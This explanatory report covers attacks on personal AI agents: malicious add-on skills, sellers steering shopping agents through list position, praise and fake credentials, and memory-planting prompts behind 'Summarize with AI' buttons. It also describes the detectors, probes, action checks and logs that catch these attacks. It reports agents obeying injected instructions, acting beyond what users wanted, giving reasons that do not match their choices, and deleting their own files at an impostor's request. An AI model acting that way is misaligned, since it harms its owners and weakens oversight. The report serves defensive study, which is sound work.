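**Review before publication** was largely missing from ClawHub. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found no rigorous code audit or signature check there. It proposes examining both a skill's code and its description, since either can carry an attack. The main difficulty is false alarms. The pattern search by Liu and colleagues flagged 4,287 skills, of which fewer than 4% proved malicious. Running the flagged skills in a sandbox narrowed the list to 762, which two people could review by hand. The registries removed all 157 skills that the team confirmed as malicious.

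**Signing** attaches a cryptographic code to an add-on, which lets the owner's software check who published it and whether anyone has changed it since. This makes impersonation harder, but it doesn't show that the publisher is honest. The signature also covers only the signed files, and ClawHavoc's malware was in a separate download.

**Scanning a store** can catch harmful add-ons after publication, especially copies of known malware. But Koi found that some ClawHavoc downloads were password-protected, which prevented automated scanners from reading their contents. Removed skills may also return because attackers republish them under new names.

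**Fixing a version** means the agent runs only the exact copy of an add-on that the owner approved. The software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the files, and refuses to run the add-on if the fingerprint changes. PolicyLayer, a security vendor, recommends this for tool servers. Fixing the version would stop a later update from introducing an attack, but it would have missed the attack in the WhatsApp demonstration because the same program supplied both descriptions.

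**Asking the owner again when a tool's description changes** would have exposed that switch. PolicyLayer also advises apps to show the full description, because many cut it short. The owner still has to read the new text and recognize that a fact-of-the-day tool has no reason to mention WhatsApp.

**Separating add-ons** can mean sandboxing their code or keeping them in separate contexts. A sandbox keeps an add-on's code away from the owner's files, which would limit the damage from a malicious script. To stop one tool's description from affecting another tool, the harness would also have to keep the two in separate contexts, but the agent could then no longer combine them freely in one task.

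Malwarebytes recommends removing any browser extension that the owner does not fully trust and turning off "Act without asking". Running Claude for Chrome in a separate browser profile with no other extensions would also isolate it from them. A separate profile might not have been enough to protect Dispatch. Weizman warns that an extension on a home computer could have sent commands to a work laptop signed in to the same Claude account, although the published test used only one machine.

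## Sellers and websites that game an agent's choices

A seller can profit from a personal agent by getting it to prefer one product over another, without hijacking it or getting the owner to install anything. The agent keeps working on the owner's request, such as one for a pair of headphones. The owner gets a real product at the listed price and has little reason to suspect anything.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) cites estimates that 30% to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made a purchase with AI help in December 2025. Neither figure measures how many let an agent choose the product.

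### How an agent chooses

The agent usually starts with a search. The harness puts the results into the model's context as a page or a list, with each product's title, price, rating and description. The model compares the products with the request, may open a few pages or write to a seller, and picks one. If the owner asked for good headphones under $150, many products will qualify, and the choice among them depends on the model's leanings.

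Those leanings vary a lot even when no seller is trying to exploit them. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models the same 3,600 hotel choices, using 179 real New York properties. GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, while the much smaller Phi-4 Mini averaged $393. Models may also favour their makers' products. When Latent Space asked models to recommend coding agents, Anthropic's tended to recommend Claude Code and OpenAI's tended to recommend Codex, although some GPT models recommended Claude.

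A seller can try to exploit these leanings by adjusting the wording of a listing, claiming endorsements, replying quickly or planting a preference in the agent's memory. The platform controls the order of the list, but sellers can often pay for a better position.

### Position, tags and ratings

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, tested agents in a mock online shop. The researchers shuffled the products' positions and varied their prices, ratings and review counts. They also added tags at random, so any effect of a tag could not be due to the product's quality.

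They then fitted a standard model of choice in which each feature adds to a product's score. Adding *b* to the score multiplies the odds of a purchase by *e*^*b*. For Claude Sonnet 4, the shop's "Overall Pick" tag added 1.06 to the score, which multiplied the odds by about 2.9. The table shows how each change would affect a product that the agent otherwise chose 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
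|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents were somewhat less likely to choose advertised products and much more likely to choose products the platform endorsed. Small differences in rating also affected their choices, which gives sellers a reason to buy fake reviews.

Position had a large effect too. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time when it appeared in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it appeared in the middle of the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller who moved up from the second row to the first could roughly double the price without losing sales. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the effect persisted when they received a plain text list instead of a web page.

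These models are now old, but a later poster by Besbes and colleagues reports effects in the same directions for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, though it gives no figures. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026), a study of 7,000 shopping sessions, found that position affected the final choice mainly when models used less reasoning effort. Very weak models can fail completely. Five of the small models that Kireyev tested picked the first hotel between 88% and 100% of the time, so whoever ordered the list effectively chose the hotel. An agent may therefore be easier to steer if its owner picks a cheap model or a fast setting to save money.

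### What praise is worth

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the value of a sales claim in money. They showed a model two closely matched products, added one sentence to one product's description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase is the sentence's "price-equivalent".

Telling GPT-4o that a pair of headphones was a bestseller with over 10,000 customers was worth 12.9% of the price, or about $17 on a $130 pair. A recommendation from audio experts was worth 19.8%, but a warning that only a few were left was worth only 1.6%. The audio experts' recommendation was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine, so GPT-4o did consider to some extent whether the endorsement was relevant.

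At equal prices, GPT-4o nearly always chose the product with the added sentence, whether it was a bestseller claim or a neutral fact. The neutral fact stopped working once the product cost about 2% more, so counting choices at equal prices would have hidden most of the difference between the two sentences.

The study covers 113,472 trials, but GPT-4o is an old model and its results don't carry over directly to other models. An expert recommendation offset a price premium of 14.0% for Llama-3.3-70B and 1.6% for Claude Sonnet. This comparison is imperfect because a model that gives little weight to price will accept a large premium even for a weak claim.

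Praise can also lead an agent to choose something that doesn't work. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had models choose between two tools, such as email senders or weather services, that differed only in specified ways. Adding several kinds of praise, none of it checkable, raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points with both GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Adding a checkable specification raised the share only about as much as adding a single superlative.

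In some trials, the praised tool had a numerical limit too low for the job, such as a 5 MB limit when the task involved a 300 MB file. Nano picked the inadequate tool in 16% of these trials without praise and 51% with it. For mini, which was tested on fewer tasks, the share rose from 0% to 21%. Neither model picked a praised tool that covered the wrong region or language, so praise had the most effect when the model had to compare numbers.

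Putting the limits in separate fields and removing the sales text raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%. In a more exploratory test of five models, a "Sponsored" label cut the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points for four of them. A warning that some tools came from commercial partners clearly affected only Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Fast replies and false credentials

Some agents also negotiate. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft team built a simulated market where customers' agents could search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 invented restaurants or contractors.

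Response speed mattered more than anything else the team measured. Agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, and some never waited for a second. This gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. A restaurant could win more bookings by answering faster than by improving its food or cutting its prices. A harness that collected all the offers and shuffled them before showing them to the model would remove most of the reward for speed.

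The team also added false awards, invented customer reviews, scare stories about competitors and two kinds of prompt injection to the businesses' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most attempts. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the manipulative business. False awards and reviews also won extra payments from the two smaller models.

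Agents that resisted false credentials could still shop badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest to manipulate, but in some conditions it accepted the first offer every time.

### When sellers have agents too

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when AI agents write the listings. Ten real data tools competed to answer questions about Amazon products, and another ten to answer questions about Instagram accounts. The researchers ran the tools beforehand, so they knew which ones could answer each question. The buyers, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only the tools' descriptions.

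Each seller's agent knew what its tool returned and could rewrite the description before each of 19 rounds. Its only goal was to get selected more often, and the instructions didn't encourage exaggeration or ask for honesty.

All five seller models wrote descriptions that claimed more and more. With four of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers still found tools that worked. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average Amazon listing eventually claimed 5.6 types of data that the tool usually failed to return, up from 0.4 in the vendors' original descriptions. The sellers also copied one another until the buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and mostly took the first one listed.

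The share of Amazon questions that buyers got answered fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice. On Instagram it fell from 77% to 40%. Strong buyer models did not prevent this, because they had only the descriptions to judge by. In a shorter rerun on Amazon, adding one sentence that told the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools returned kept the exaggeration mild. But vendors write their sellers' instructions, and a vendor who benefits from exaggeration may leave that sentence out.

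### Preferences planted through "Summarize with AI" buttons

The best evidence that companies try to game assistants comes from a Microsoft study published in February 2026. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email. They found 50 different prompts designed to plant a favourable memory of a company or website. The prompts came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law. One was a security vendor. Microsoft calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

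The prompts were often behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary of the page, as the reader expects, but it also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future. The text arrives where the reader normally types, so the assistant has little reason to treat it as someone else's. If the assistant saves the preference, it can affect later answers like any other memory.

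Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the preference or whether anyone bought something as a result. The effect varied by assistant and changed over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Microsoft's example of an executive who signs a costly contract because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

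The study also counted only companies whose links appeared in the email that Microsoft examined, so its total of 31 doesn't show how common the practice is across the web. The practice may spread easily because free software lets website owners add such buttons without writing the prompts themselves.

### Planting material for assistants to find

Other sellers try to change what an assistant finds when it searches. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) describes a Chinese trade that the media exposed on 15 March, consumer rights day. Firms mass-produced fake reviews and fictitious experts for AI systems to draw on. In one case, AI platforms recommended a smart bracelet that did not exist.

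The newspaper found that the exposure had drawn more attention to the business and that sellers now describe it in milder terms, such as managing a brand's sources. Wang Dingtao, who follows the industry, said firms ask an assistant about a product before and after their work. They consider the job basically done if the client's brand now appears with the desired description. The customers are often smaller brands that can't afford to advertise on large platforms.

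Such efforts don't always work. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that four AI search tools cited an invented concept within a week of researchers posting about it, but that the researchers' other topics mostly didn't appear.

A bad recommendation doesn't prove gaming either. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, covers a test in which the company Podqi asked assistants where to buy 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky shopping sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. More than half of those answers recommended the site as a place to shop. The test doesn't show that the sites tried to attract AI systems, and some may only have deceived the search engines the assistants relied on.

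### Where optimization ends and manipulation begins

Marketers call the wider practice *generative engine optimization* (GEO), writing content so that AI systems are more likely to cite or choose it. Much of it is harmless. For example, a shop that clearly states a product's battery life helps both the agent and its owner. At the other extreme are hidden instructions that influence an assistant's choice of vendor. *The Grounding Wars Are Coming* (Virji, 2026) warns marketers and buyers about them and calls them "black-hat", a search marketing term for tricks that break the rules.

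| What the seller writes | Example | Effect in a controlled test |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Text that tells the agent to choose this business | Often redirected every payment with weak models, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| False claims | Data that a tool does not return | Cut buyers' success on Amazon from 89% to about 30% with one seller model |
| Honest but tailored descriptions | A rewrite that adds no invented features | Raised market share by 2.7 to 5.6 points on average, with no clear change in 75% of cases |

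The last row comes from *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, in which a seller's AI rewrote one product's description to appeal to the buyer's model. Most rewrites had little effect, but one raised a phone cover's share of sales by 23.6 percentage points. The buyers in that test were the three older models.

Buecheler and colleagues use truthfulness to separate legitimate persuasion from manipulation. This test is practical because sellers can usually tell whether a claim is true, and others can often check it. But their results show that a truthful seller can still gain substantially from wording. GPT-4o was willing to pay 22.3% more when a description said that nine out of ten buyers kept the product than when it said that one in ten returned it, although the two statements give the same information. Llama-3.3-70B had no preference between them.

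Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, propose a stricter standard, under which platforms would ban content engineered to steer the agent that reads it. They distinguish claims that a reader can assess from content that exploits how the reader processes information. They also showed that a literally true listing can mislead an agent when false material elsewhere on the web changes what the listing appears to mean. They are more concerned about agents than about people because a seller can test wording as often as needed on nearly the same model that the buyer uses.

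Read literally, that rule would cover most advertising, including the honest rewrites in the table. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is hard to draw when a seller tailors text to how an agent weighs legitimate evidence.

The effect on the buyer is a better guide to the doubtful cases. In 11 of the 16 markets where exaggeration stayed mild, Tang and colleagues found that buyers got more of their questions answered than before, because detailed descriptions helped them tell the useful tools apart. The praise in Wang's test was also meant to win the agent's choice, but it gave nano no useful information and led it to tools that could not do the job. Hidden instructions are easier to judge because they work by keeping the owner from knowing that someone else has given the agent an order.

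### What the rules cover

Existing rules deal best with false claims. All 15 platforms that Davidson and colleagues surveyed require sellers to tell the truth about their own products. This rule makes sense whether a human or an agent reads the listing, because a false claim that fools an agent still costs a person money.

None of the 15 platforms has a rule that specifically protects the agent. The closest rules forbid hidden text and keyword stuffing, which means filling a page with search terms to improve its ranking. They might apply to an instruction hidden in a listing, but not to visible, true text that exploits a model's weakness. A marketplace's listing rules would also do little about a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's own website.

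Consumer-protection norms already restrict tactics that bypass people's judgment, such as false urgency. It is less clear how they should apply to a true sentence that has no effect on people but strongly affects one model. Even with a new rule, checking how every listing affects every agent would be too expensive for a large platform. Davidson and colleagues suggest spot checks as a deterrent.

### How people find this kind of gaming

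To find planted preferences, Microsoft advises security teams to search email, chat messages and click records for links that open an AI assistant with a request already filled in. Requests that mention memory, trust or citations deserve a closer look. A match in the click records shows that someone opened the link, but not that the assistant saved anything. A company could also avoid the search by wording the request differently.

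Owners can hover over a button to see the full address before clicking, and can review what their assistant has saved. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes a saved entry from Microsoft's demonstration that looked like an ordinary preference. It was filed under the user's interests and listed a certain website as the user's preferred source of productivity advice. Microsoft recommends deleting entries the owner does not remember creating, and clearing the whole memory after clicking a suspicious link.

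If a seller only changed a listing, the agent's memory may contain no evidence of manipulation. A tester can instead repeat the same choice with the products in a different order, or with the sales text removed, and check whether the answer changes. A single changed answer is weak evidence because models can vary from run to run, so the studies above repeated their tests many times. An owner could still try the test before an expensive purchase.

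Platforms can go further by comparing claims with what products actually do. Tang and colleagues suggest showing buyers a record of the data each tool has returned. In their markets, claims that contradicted the sellers' own evidence rose sharply within the first three rewrites, by the time buyers' success began to fall. A platform that tracked these claims would have had an early warning. Data tools are easier to check than headphones or restaurants because a platform can run them automatically.

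Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give its sources. The sources are worth checking, but the explanation may not reflect what influenced the choice. Davidson and colleagues compared models' stated reasons with how their rankings had changed, and found that the two did not match in about 30% of the cases where the model mentioned the misleading material. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 called the material fabricated but still moved the seller's product up the list.

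## Detecting that an agent is being manipulated

Owners seldom see manipulation happen, so software does most of the detecting. A detector can examine the incoming text, the model's internal activity as it processes that text, the action the agent proposes, or the records the agent leaves behind. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly places filters where an agent takes in information, safeguards where it acts, and logs throughout.

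Detectors miss some attacks and flag some harmless items. Most give each item a score, and whoever runs the detector sets the threshold above which an item counts as suspicious. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless items that the detector flags. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate, since a detector that flagged every item would catch every attack.

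### Why most alarms can be false

The usefulness of an alarm also depends on the *base rate*, the share of items that are malicious. Suppose an email service screens a million items, of which 100 are malicious, with a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. The detector raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of the 999,900 harmless items), so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

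In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | about 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | about 49% |

When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms matters far more than catching more attacks. Catching all 100 attacks instead of 95 would barely change these shares. If 1% of the items were malicious, about half of the alarms from the detector in the first row would be correct. The same product can therefore be useful to someone under sustained attack and a nuisance to people who are rarely attacked.

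The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. Discarding a flagged email could make the user miss an invitation, while sending it to a slower check might delay it by only a second.

### Classifiers that read incoming content

A content classifier reads an email, web page or tool result before the agent does and scores how likely it is to contain an injection. The software can then withhold the item, stop the task or ask the owner. Most of these classifiers are small models that cost little to run and that a developer can add without changing the agent.

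Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on the records and confirmations that agents receive from their tools, using data from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, a customer service simulation. Liu first replayed the correct tool calls for each task without any attack, so every flag was a false alarm. Liu then planted known attacks and measured how many each detector caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless results.

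| Detector | AgentDojo: harmless results flagged at the default threshold | AgentDojo: tasks blocked | AgentDojo: attacks caught at 1% false positives | τ-bench: harmless results flagged at the default threshold | τ-bench: attacks caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 0.0% | 90.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
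| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 46.2% | 15.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 11.0% | 52.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 66.9% | 10.1% |

One false alarm can block a whole task, and most tasks involve several tool results, so ProtectAI v2 would have blocked 69% of AgentDojo tasks by flagging 30% of the results. The same detector flagged only 1.2% of emails and 0.5% of web pages, so a test on ordinary prose would have given little indication of how often it flags tool results. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to a message confirming that a password had been updated.

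Detection rates did not carry over well from one test to another. At 1% false positives, PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in a third benchmark, BIPIA, but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. Its published training data contains 1,116 examples from BIPIA. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the tests. It was trained on injections planted in documents and tool results, which resemble what an agent reads. Training on an attack's wording helped much less. PIGuard's training data included most of the τ-bench attacks as short prompts, but it caught them no more often than the τ-bench attacks it had not been trained on.

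A provider therefore learns little from a detector's advertised score and needs to test the detector on data from its own agent. Liu's figures are also upper bounds, because published detectors do worse against attackers who adapt to them.

Web pages pose a similar problem because they are full of legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Perplexity and two universities, tested detectors on pairs of pages that differed only in whether they contained an injection. Most of the injections came from live websites. The detection rates below are calculated from the study's accuracy and false-positive rates, given that half the pages were harmless.

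| Detector, reading a page's HTML | Attacks caught | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |

On 1,000 harmless pages, GPT-6 Astra would raise about 143 false alarms, compared with about 14 for BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model that the team trained on similar pairs of pages. BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, while the leading general-purpose models cost $19 to $181. But its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages, and Liu's results suggest that this advantage could disappear on pages from other sources. Its false-positive rate also rose to 7.4% when it read the same pages in Markdown, a simpler text format.

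The collection probably makes detection look easier than it is. It includes an injection from a live website only if Perplexity's own classifier or a search for typical phrases flagged the page and other models then classified it as containing an injection. The test therefore leaves out attacks on live websites that this process missed because they resembled ordinary text.

A separate detector can help even when the agent's own model is good at recognizing attacks. Chen and colleagues tested fifteen models and found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection while doing a task, the same model had flagged the page when asked only to classify it.

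#### What the owner's request adds

A classifier that sees only the content can't compare it with the owner's request. "Reply with the new date and party size" is harmless when the owner wants to move a dinner but odd when the owner only wants to read a menu. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), a ProtectAI classifier that saw only the content caught 89% of attacks with 7% false positives. A small language model that also saw the user's request caught about 99% and raised fewer than half as many false alarms. Prompt-Guard-86M, which also saw only the content, caught 90% of attacks but flagged 69% of harmless items, many of them ordinary how-to text.

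Adding the request to an existing classifier's input may not improve detection. When Liu did this with the detector Sheltron, its detection rate on AgentDojo fell from 20% to 9% at a 1% false-positive rate. Sheltron's makers do not document that use, so the model may never have learned to compare the request with the tool result. Two general-purpose language models given both caught between 54% and 78% of attacks at the same false-positive rate, though the best specialized detectors caught more.

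A general-purpose model's results also depend heavily on how the developer words the question. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four wordings with one model, and the detection rate for indirect injections ranged from 11% (with 1.4% false positives) to 93% (with 18.9%). It also found that ProtectAI's detector caught only 8% of indirect injections, with 4.2% false positives, compared with 89% in the test above. The two tests used different data, and neither figure predicts how well the detector would work on a particular owner's mail.

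Speed also matters, since a check by a large language model takes about a second per item. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google avoids some of this delay. Chrome's classifier examines each page while the agent's main model plans its next step, then blocks actions based on any content it identifies as an attack. Parker, who works on Chrome's security, concedes that the classifier "cannot flag everything" that might influence the model.

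### Signals from inside the model

A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, called hidden states or activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the text if the total passes a threshold. Running it takes little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations.

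A probe needs access to the model's internals, so providers and people who run open models can use one, but an OpenClaw owner who connects to a commercial model over the internet can't. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs probes on the tool results that its agents read in many products.

Such probes can score well by learning incidental patterns in a benchmark. Researchers often report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In a standard test with AgentDojo, Kale and Vishwanath's probes scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on six open models. But a simple formula that used only the position in the conversation and the length of the text scored between 0.91 and 0.98 without examining the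 model. Both features help identify attacks in AgentDojo because injections arrive at predictable moments and usually make the text longer.

The researchers compared each attack with harmless versions of the same moment to see what the probes had learned. They then trained an improved probe on data with more harmless examples. The table shows the median share of cases flagged at the default threshold, for applications seen in training and for new ones.

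| What the model had just read | Standard probe, familiar applications | Improved probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Improved probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual result, without an injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| A harmless notice formatted like an attack | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| A harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
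| An attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probe caught nearly every attack but also flagged most of the harmless cases. The harmless examples prevented many of these false alarms in familiar applications. In new applications, the improved probe still raised few false alarms but missed more of the plain-text attacks. Owners often connect agents to new services, so the results for new applications better indicate how the probe would perform in daily use.

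The improved probe looks better at a stricter threshold. When the researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of normal results in the training applications, the probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in familiar applications and 82% of those that had fooled it in new ones. The agent itself had ignored many of the attacks that the probe missed in new applications.

Kale and Vishwanath use the probe as a first filter that sends suspicious items to a slower model. If 1% of tool results contained an attack, then out of every million results in familiar applications, the standard probe at its default threshold would send 315,000 for a second check, and the improved probe would send 74,000. At one second per check, that is about 88 hours of checking for the standard probe and 21 for the improved one. These findings come from one simulated benchmark and six open models, so they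 don't show how well Anthropic's probes work.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) similarly concluded in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* that, for an agent that works from screenshots, a probe's near-perfect score did not prove that it had detected malicious content. Probes can nonetheless outperform a language model that reads the text. At a 3.5% false positive rate, the probe in *When Benchmarks Lie* caught 68% of indirect injections, while the best practical version of the language-model check caught 46%.

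A flag from a probe can trigger a warning to the agent instead of blocking anything. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses a probe to insert a caution into the agent's reasoning. Anthropic takes a similar approach in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when a probe flags a web page or file, the agent still receives it, with a warning to treat it as suspect and concentrate on what the user asked for. A false alarm then does little harm, but a persuasive attack may succeed despite the warning.

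### Checks that compare an action with the request

An action check tests whether the owner would want what the agent is about to do. It compares the proposed action with the owner's request, then approves or blocks it. If the owner asked for a summary of the week's mail and the agent tries to send a bank statement to a stranger, the check can block the action without finding the attack that caused it.

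In December 2025, Google described the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that reviews each action Chrome's agent plans. The critic receives only information about the action, never the unfiltered web page, so text on the page cannot manipulate it directly. If it rejects an action, it sends feedback to the main model, which can make a new plan. After repeated rejections, the agent can hand control back to the user. Google acknowledges that the critic has less context than the main model but argues that its job is also simpler. Google's post does not include detection or false-positive rates.

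Anthropic has published figures for a similar check in Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most requests for the user's approval. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not tool results, which may contain an attack, or the agent's own messages, which might argue for a bad action. A fast first stage answers only yes or no. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons through it before deciding whether to allow it.

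| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send out data missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the false alarms but also cleared some dangerous actions that the first had caught. The test included only 52 "overeager" actions, in which the agent went further than its user wanted with no attacker involved, so the true miss rate for these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to.

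A false alarm normally leads to one retry, because the agent learns why the check blocked the action and looks for another way. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a job with 100 checked actions has about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and consults the user.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that auto mode's check blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands, while paid testers who saw the same commands refused 13.6%. Willison pointed out that auto mode would still not have prevented the other 11%. The safety company Apollo Research also tested the check with artificial attacks. Anthropic then gave the check more information about the environment it protects, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In late October Anthropic began extending auto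 mode to most Claude apps, but these measurements all concern programming.

Action checks are weakest when the harmful action resembles the one the owner wanted. Suppose the owner asks the agent to pay a restaurant's deposit, and a forged email supplies the account number. The payment looks like the one the owner requested, and a check that doesn't include the email can't trace where the number came from. Anthropic accepts this loss of information to keep hostile text away from the check. If a seller got an agent to choose the wrong headphones, the purchase would also pass, since buying headphones was the task.

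Other action checks look for one kind of harm. When OpenAI's Safe Url detects that an agent is about to send private information to an outsider, it either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to try another way. It doesn't need to determine whether the email that prompted the transfer was deceptive.

### Reviewing the logs afterwards

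The last chance to detect a manipulation is to review the record of what the agent read, did and saved. A reviewer, human or automated, can compare events that looked harmless one at a time, such as an address that came from a stranger's email in March and a payment to that address in May. The reviewer can then list suspicious sessions and, if the log is detailed enough, memories to delete and people to warn. Review doesn't delay the agent's work, but it also can't recall an email that the agent has already sent.

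A log is useful only if it is complete and the agent cannot alter it. The agent Ash deleted its own memory and settings files at an impostor's request, and it could have deleted a log kept in the same place. Qi and colleagues call for records that reveal tampering. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, identifies the harness as a natural place to keep logs because every action passes through it. Chrome shows users a work log of each step as it happens, but this helps only those who are watching.

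Reviews can involve a lot of sorting, as *BrowseSafe++* shows. Chen and colleagues started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year. The agent's own classifier had flagged roughly 603,000 of them, and a search for typical phrases supplied most of the others. About 1.09 million pages remained after the team removed duplicates. Three leading models then judged each page twice, making more than six million judgments in total, and the team kept pages with at least four votes out of six. Only 58,036 pages, or 5.3%, passed. Even if the classifier had flagged every page that passed, about nine in ten of its flags would have gone unconfirmed.

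This result fits the base-rate calculation, in which most of what a detector flags can turn out to be harmless when it screens a very large number of pages. It isn't a false-positive rate, because the study doesn't include the total number of pages the agent read. The models that voted can also be wrong.

Reviews can also show how well other safeguards work. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. Neither company's review produced a detection rate, which would require knowing how many attacks went unflagged.

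Reviewers' findings can improve the faster detectors. OpenAI says it can quickly update its automated monitors to block newly discovered attacks, which is harder to do by retraining a model. These updates come too late to help the first victim but might protect later targets of the same attack.

### OpenAI's argument against relying on filters

In March 2026 OpenAI argued that filters that classify incoming text as malicious or ordinary usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognizing one is as hard as recognizing a lie, often without the context needed to judge it. For example, the email about a company restructuring worked half the time in a test. To recognize it as an attack, a filter would have needed to know that the meeting it mentioned never took place or that nobody had authorized the transfer of personal data, and it could not have learned either from the email's wording.

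OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and doesn't rely on the worker to spot every lie, so it limits how much the worker can give away. OpenAI argues that designers should likewise limit the damage that successfully manipulating an agent can do.

In a study of email assistants by Torres and colleagues, the filter PromptArmor caught most attacks written as orders but very few of those written as news or polite requests. A better classifier might narrow that gap, but it couldn't verify a colleague's new address using only the email that states it.

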